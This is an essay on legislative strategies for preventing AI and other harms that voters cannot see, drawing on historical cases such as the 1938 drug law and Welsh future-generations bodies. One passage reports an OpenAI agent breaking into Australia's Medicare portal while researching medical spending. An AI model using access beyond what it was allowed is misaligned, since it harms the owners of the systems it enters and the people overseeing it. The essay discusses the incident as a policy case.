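Legislators usually gain little by preventing a harm that voters cannot see. Supporters of prevention have tried to change this in five ways: preparing a bill for the next scandal, using a visible harm to pass wider rules, forcing disclosure of hidden risks, writing duties that start automatically, and creating an institution responsible for the long term. Most of the evidence on how well these work comes from outside AI.

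### Having a bill ready

If a finished bill is waiting when a policy window opens, a legislator can act and claim credit while voters are still paying attention.

In the 1930s, a bill to replace the weak 1906 US food and drug law was stuck in Congress for five years. *Part II*, a page from the Food and Drug Administration's official history, describes the agency's exhibit of harmful products that were legal under the old law, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors", but Congress still did not pass the bill.

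In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the FDA could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

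President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports of deaths. Congress could respond quickly because a bill was already pending, but not in time to save the people who had taken the medicine. The disaster led Congress to add what was probably the law's most important provision, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

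Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is the standard example of a rushed law. After a series of attacks on adults and children, the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, proposed banning pit bull terriers and three other types of dog. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast Track Legislation* describes a timetable in which the House of Commons would finish the main debate at 10 p.m., examine the details until 3 a.m. and complete the bill by 4 a.m. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the committee that poor drafting had led to court cases that a slower process could have avoided.

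The ban does not seem to have reduced bites either. The British Veterinary Association cites a review that found no significant reduction after five years, and a later study that found the rate of adult hospital admissions for dog bites in England had tripled. Other changes could explain the rise in admissions, so the review is the better evidence. Baker still defends the Act. He told the Lords committee that it worked until later amendments weakened it, and asked what people would have said to him if he had waited and a dog had killed another child.

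The main objection to preparing bills in advance is that bad laws can be prepared this way too. In 1974, after bombings in Guildford and Birmingham, Parliament quickly passed anti-terrorism powers that officials had secretly planned the year before. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against one of them, the power to hold suspects for seven days. In 1998, after the Omagh bombing, ministers added long-planned clauses on international conspiracies to a bill that Parliament passed in two days. By contrast, Congress had argued about the drug bill for years and settled most of the disputes by 1937. A draft is therefore most useful if its opponents have already had time to find its faults.

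In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicted that Congress would have another opportunity to legislate on AI. He expected it to begin shortly after the new Congress takes office in January 2027 and end when the presidential primary campaigns start, probably late that year. He expects members to care more about passing some AI law than about which one they pass. Several drafts on frontier safety already exist, but their sponsors have not settled how much state law to override. If they leave that dispute until the new Congress is ready to act, they could lose much of the time available to pass a law.

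### Using a visible harm to pass broader rules

A legislator who responds to a child's death can claim credit whether the law is narrow or broad. Advocates of broader rules therefore try to put more into the law while attention lasts. This worked in 1938, when deaths from one medicine led to a law that also covered cosmetics, medical devices and factory inspections.

In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht warned that legislators would miss a similar opportunity after a teenager's suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. He expected them to settle for age checks, parental controls and special modes for children. He argued that children can easily get around those measures by lying about their age or persuading their parents to give them an adult account. When Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. Blocking the best-known services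 may also send children to worse ones.

Narrow rules can also protect companies. Once a law requires an age check, a company can say its system worked and blame the child who got past it or the child's parents.

Leicht's larger concern is that each narrow fix makes the problem less prominent and uses up some of the attention that could have produced a broader law. Chatbots may become persuasive enough to also influence adults' everyday decisions, which a law about children would not address. He would prefer governments to set safety goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them, but he says he is not sure what the final policy should be.

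The state record only partly supports his argument. California and New York acted on chatbots in 2025, and the next year legislators introduced more than ten times as many chatbot bills and California added stricter rules. If narrow laws used up attention, interest should have fallen. But most of the attention stayed on children and self-harm, so the first laws did not lead to a general debate about persuasive AI.

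The usual reply to Leicht is that broad bills fail, as Utah's combined bill on child protection and AI safety did, and as the Kids Online Safety Act has so far. A legislator can reasonably choose a narrow law that will protect some children this year over a broad bill that may protect none.

In his 2026 essay, Leicht accepts part of this reply. He warns that if advocates just add frontier safety rules to a popular bill, negotiators will drop them as soon as they cause trouble. He suggests writing one rule that deals with both problems. For example, a law could require companies to test chatbots for flattery and deception rather than check users' ages. Such tests could protect children now and would become more useful as models become more capable.

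California's SB 1119 requires outside audits of companion chatbots. This creates work for independent auditors, whom a stricter law on frontier AI would also need. But auditors who can check a chatbot's crisis protocol may know nothing about biological weapons, so they may not be qualified to do the audits a frontier law would require.

### Making hidden risks visible

Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers can give legislators something to respond to before there is a victim. They also make it riskier for a legislator to do nothing, because an opponent can later ask why she ignored a warning.

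The best recent example is the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and it broke in on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

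OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Even so, within two months of the email, the government had promised a dedicated AI regulator and independent checks of models. According to Information Age, companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" could also face significant penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

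A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour rule like New York's, and the rule had covered this kind of break-in, Australia would have heard about it by mid-August, nearly four weeks earlier. But the rule would not have shortened the eight weeks or so before OpenAI recorded the incident, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look harder.

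Whistleblowers can reveal findings that a company has kept private. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn led the hearing where she testified and introduced the Kids Online Safety Act about four months later. Her disclosures helped put the subject on the agenda but did not get the bill passed.

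Public records of AI incidents also favour harms that are already visible. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases based on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or diffuse ones. Compulsory reporting does little to correct this, because California's and New York's rules apply only to a handful of developers and to severe incidents. The rules also do not require companies to publish their reports, so officials may learn of a danger that voters never hear about.

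Even complete reports could mislead legislators who don't consider how much a system is used. Suppose chatbots gave harmful advice about suicide in 100 of a million relevant conversations one year, and in 200 of four million the next. The number of harmful conversations has doubled, but the risk in each conversation has halved, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A legislator who sees only the number of harmful conversations might conclude that safeguards are failing when they are improving. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much people use a system separately from how much harm it does.

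The most useful tool for detecting biased hiring software is an audit that compares results across all applicants. New York City has required employers to publish such audits since 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The city's law lets employers judge whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

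The main objection to transparency rules is that companies often control what outsiders can see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company and report incidents. This would improve on self-reporting, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it at any time.

### Thresholds and delegated powers

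A legislature can pass a law now whose duties apply only when a model, a company or a risk crosses a defined threshold. Companies have less reason to fight a rule that may not affect them for years, and legislators don't have to find another majority during a crisis. A legislature can also authorize an agency to decide when and how to act.

The 1938 drug law gave the FDA authority over new drugs. In the early 1960s, the agency used that authority to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market while it was on sale in other countries. Congress did not have to vote again, because it had passed the law more than 20 years earlier in response to a different disaster.

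For AI, the threshold is hard to choose. The state frontier laws use 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's by the end of 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest model so far would cover a steadier number of new models each year. The paper estimates that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's computing would apply to about 15 new models a year.

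By late 2026 the opposite problem had also appeared. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The state laws would therefore not require a published risk summary for those models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives part of the reason: developers now improve models with methods such as synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another, and the usual calculations often leave out the computing these methods use.

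Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but said loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect the later stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A model could become much more dangerous during that stage without getting closer to the limit.

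In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes agreeing on responses to several possible crises instead of relying on one number. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan with a public authority, stating what would make them act and what they would do. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they didn't act as promised. Badly set triggers would still be a problem, because repeated false alarms would make people ignore the system and a trigger set too high would let harm build up.

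A legislature can also cancel a duty just before it takes effect. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. It allowed one cut, in 2002, then blocked later cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015. Colorado and the EU likewise postponed their duties on high-risk AI. Automatic duties work best when the people who would bear the cost are too few or too divided to win a repeal, which is not true of frontier developers.

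Delegating the decision to an agency avoids some of these problems, since the agency can revise a threshold without a new law. New York's AI office can write further rules, while California's technology department can only recommend changes. But companies may come to dominate an agency after the public stops watching, or fear of blame may make officials too cautious.

### Institutions for the long term

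Some countries have created public bodies to represent the interests of people who cannot yet vote. These bodies can make governments answer questions they would prefer to avoid, and they give at least a few officials a career reason to think beyond the next election.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The government must send parliament a report on long-term issues once in each four-year term, and the committee's 17 members prepare the reply. They rarely handle bills. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio evaluated the committee in *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon* (2020) and found that it had little direct influence on legislation but had indirect benefits, such as regular contact between members of parliament and experts.

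Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review their conduct. The bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them for a good reason, and the commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine.

In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway that would have cost more than £1 billion and that Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner, had opposed. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have reached the same decision without her. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies could point to examples of better practice but did not apply the Well-being of Future Generations Act consistently. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh parliament criticised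 slow progress and blamed it partly on short-term funding.

Giving more power to public bodies that represent future generations can make them less likely to last. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could demand information from ministries and comment on bills. It did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary had an independent commissioner with strong investigative powers, but in 2012 it made the position a deputy to the general ombudsman. Similar institutions in Finland and Wales have lasted, and governments may tolerate them because they mostly advise.

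These bodies also need the public's trust. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, tested how much trust matters in three survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In one, respondents considered a small rise in the petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. The purpose was always the same, but the researchers randomly varied which institution would manage the work.

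*Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015) reports that support for a tax was one-third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would be in charge than if Congress would. If 30% supported the tax under Congress, for example, about 40% would support it under either of the others. The difference came from people's confidence that the institution would keep its promise. Among conservatives, support doubled when local governments replaced Congress.

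Support also rose when the money went into a separate fund that the government could spend only on the stated purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise it. An independent AI commissioner might therefore reassure experts more than voters. A legislature might do better to give the job to an agency people already trust, or to reserve a fee on developers for safety testing. But the experiments concerned taxes for familiar public services, and people may find it harder to judge whether an agency has kept a promise to prevent an AI catastrophe.

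More trust in an institution also would not correct legislators' mistaken beliefs about what their voters want.

### Matching the approach to the harm

| Approach | Diffuse harms happening now | Possible catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| A bill ready in advance | Weak, because there may never be an event that opens a window | Good if a smaller incident comes first |
| Broader rules attached to a visible harm | Good when the same product causes both harms | Limited, because negotiators can drop the frontier rules |
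| Reports, audits and whistleblowers | Best, if audits cover everyone affected | Good for near misses and for what companies know |
| Thresholds and delegated powers | Useful for technical standards, such as how to test for bias | Best, if an agency can update the threshold |
| Institutions for the long term | Modest | Modest, unless they have powers that last |

Legislatures should usually measure diffuse harms first, because the people affected cannot see the pattern themselves. For example, a legislature could require large employers to report their hiring results for each group to a regulator, then decide on stricter duties after reviewing those results.

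Waiting for better measurements of a possible catastrophe may take too long, so it makes more sense to give an agency the authority to act before anyone can prove that the authority will be needed. But companies have more reason to resist this approach than any other. Sponsors of a bill that let an agency stop the release of a model should expect much the same campaign that developers and investors ran against SB 1047.
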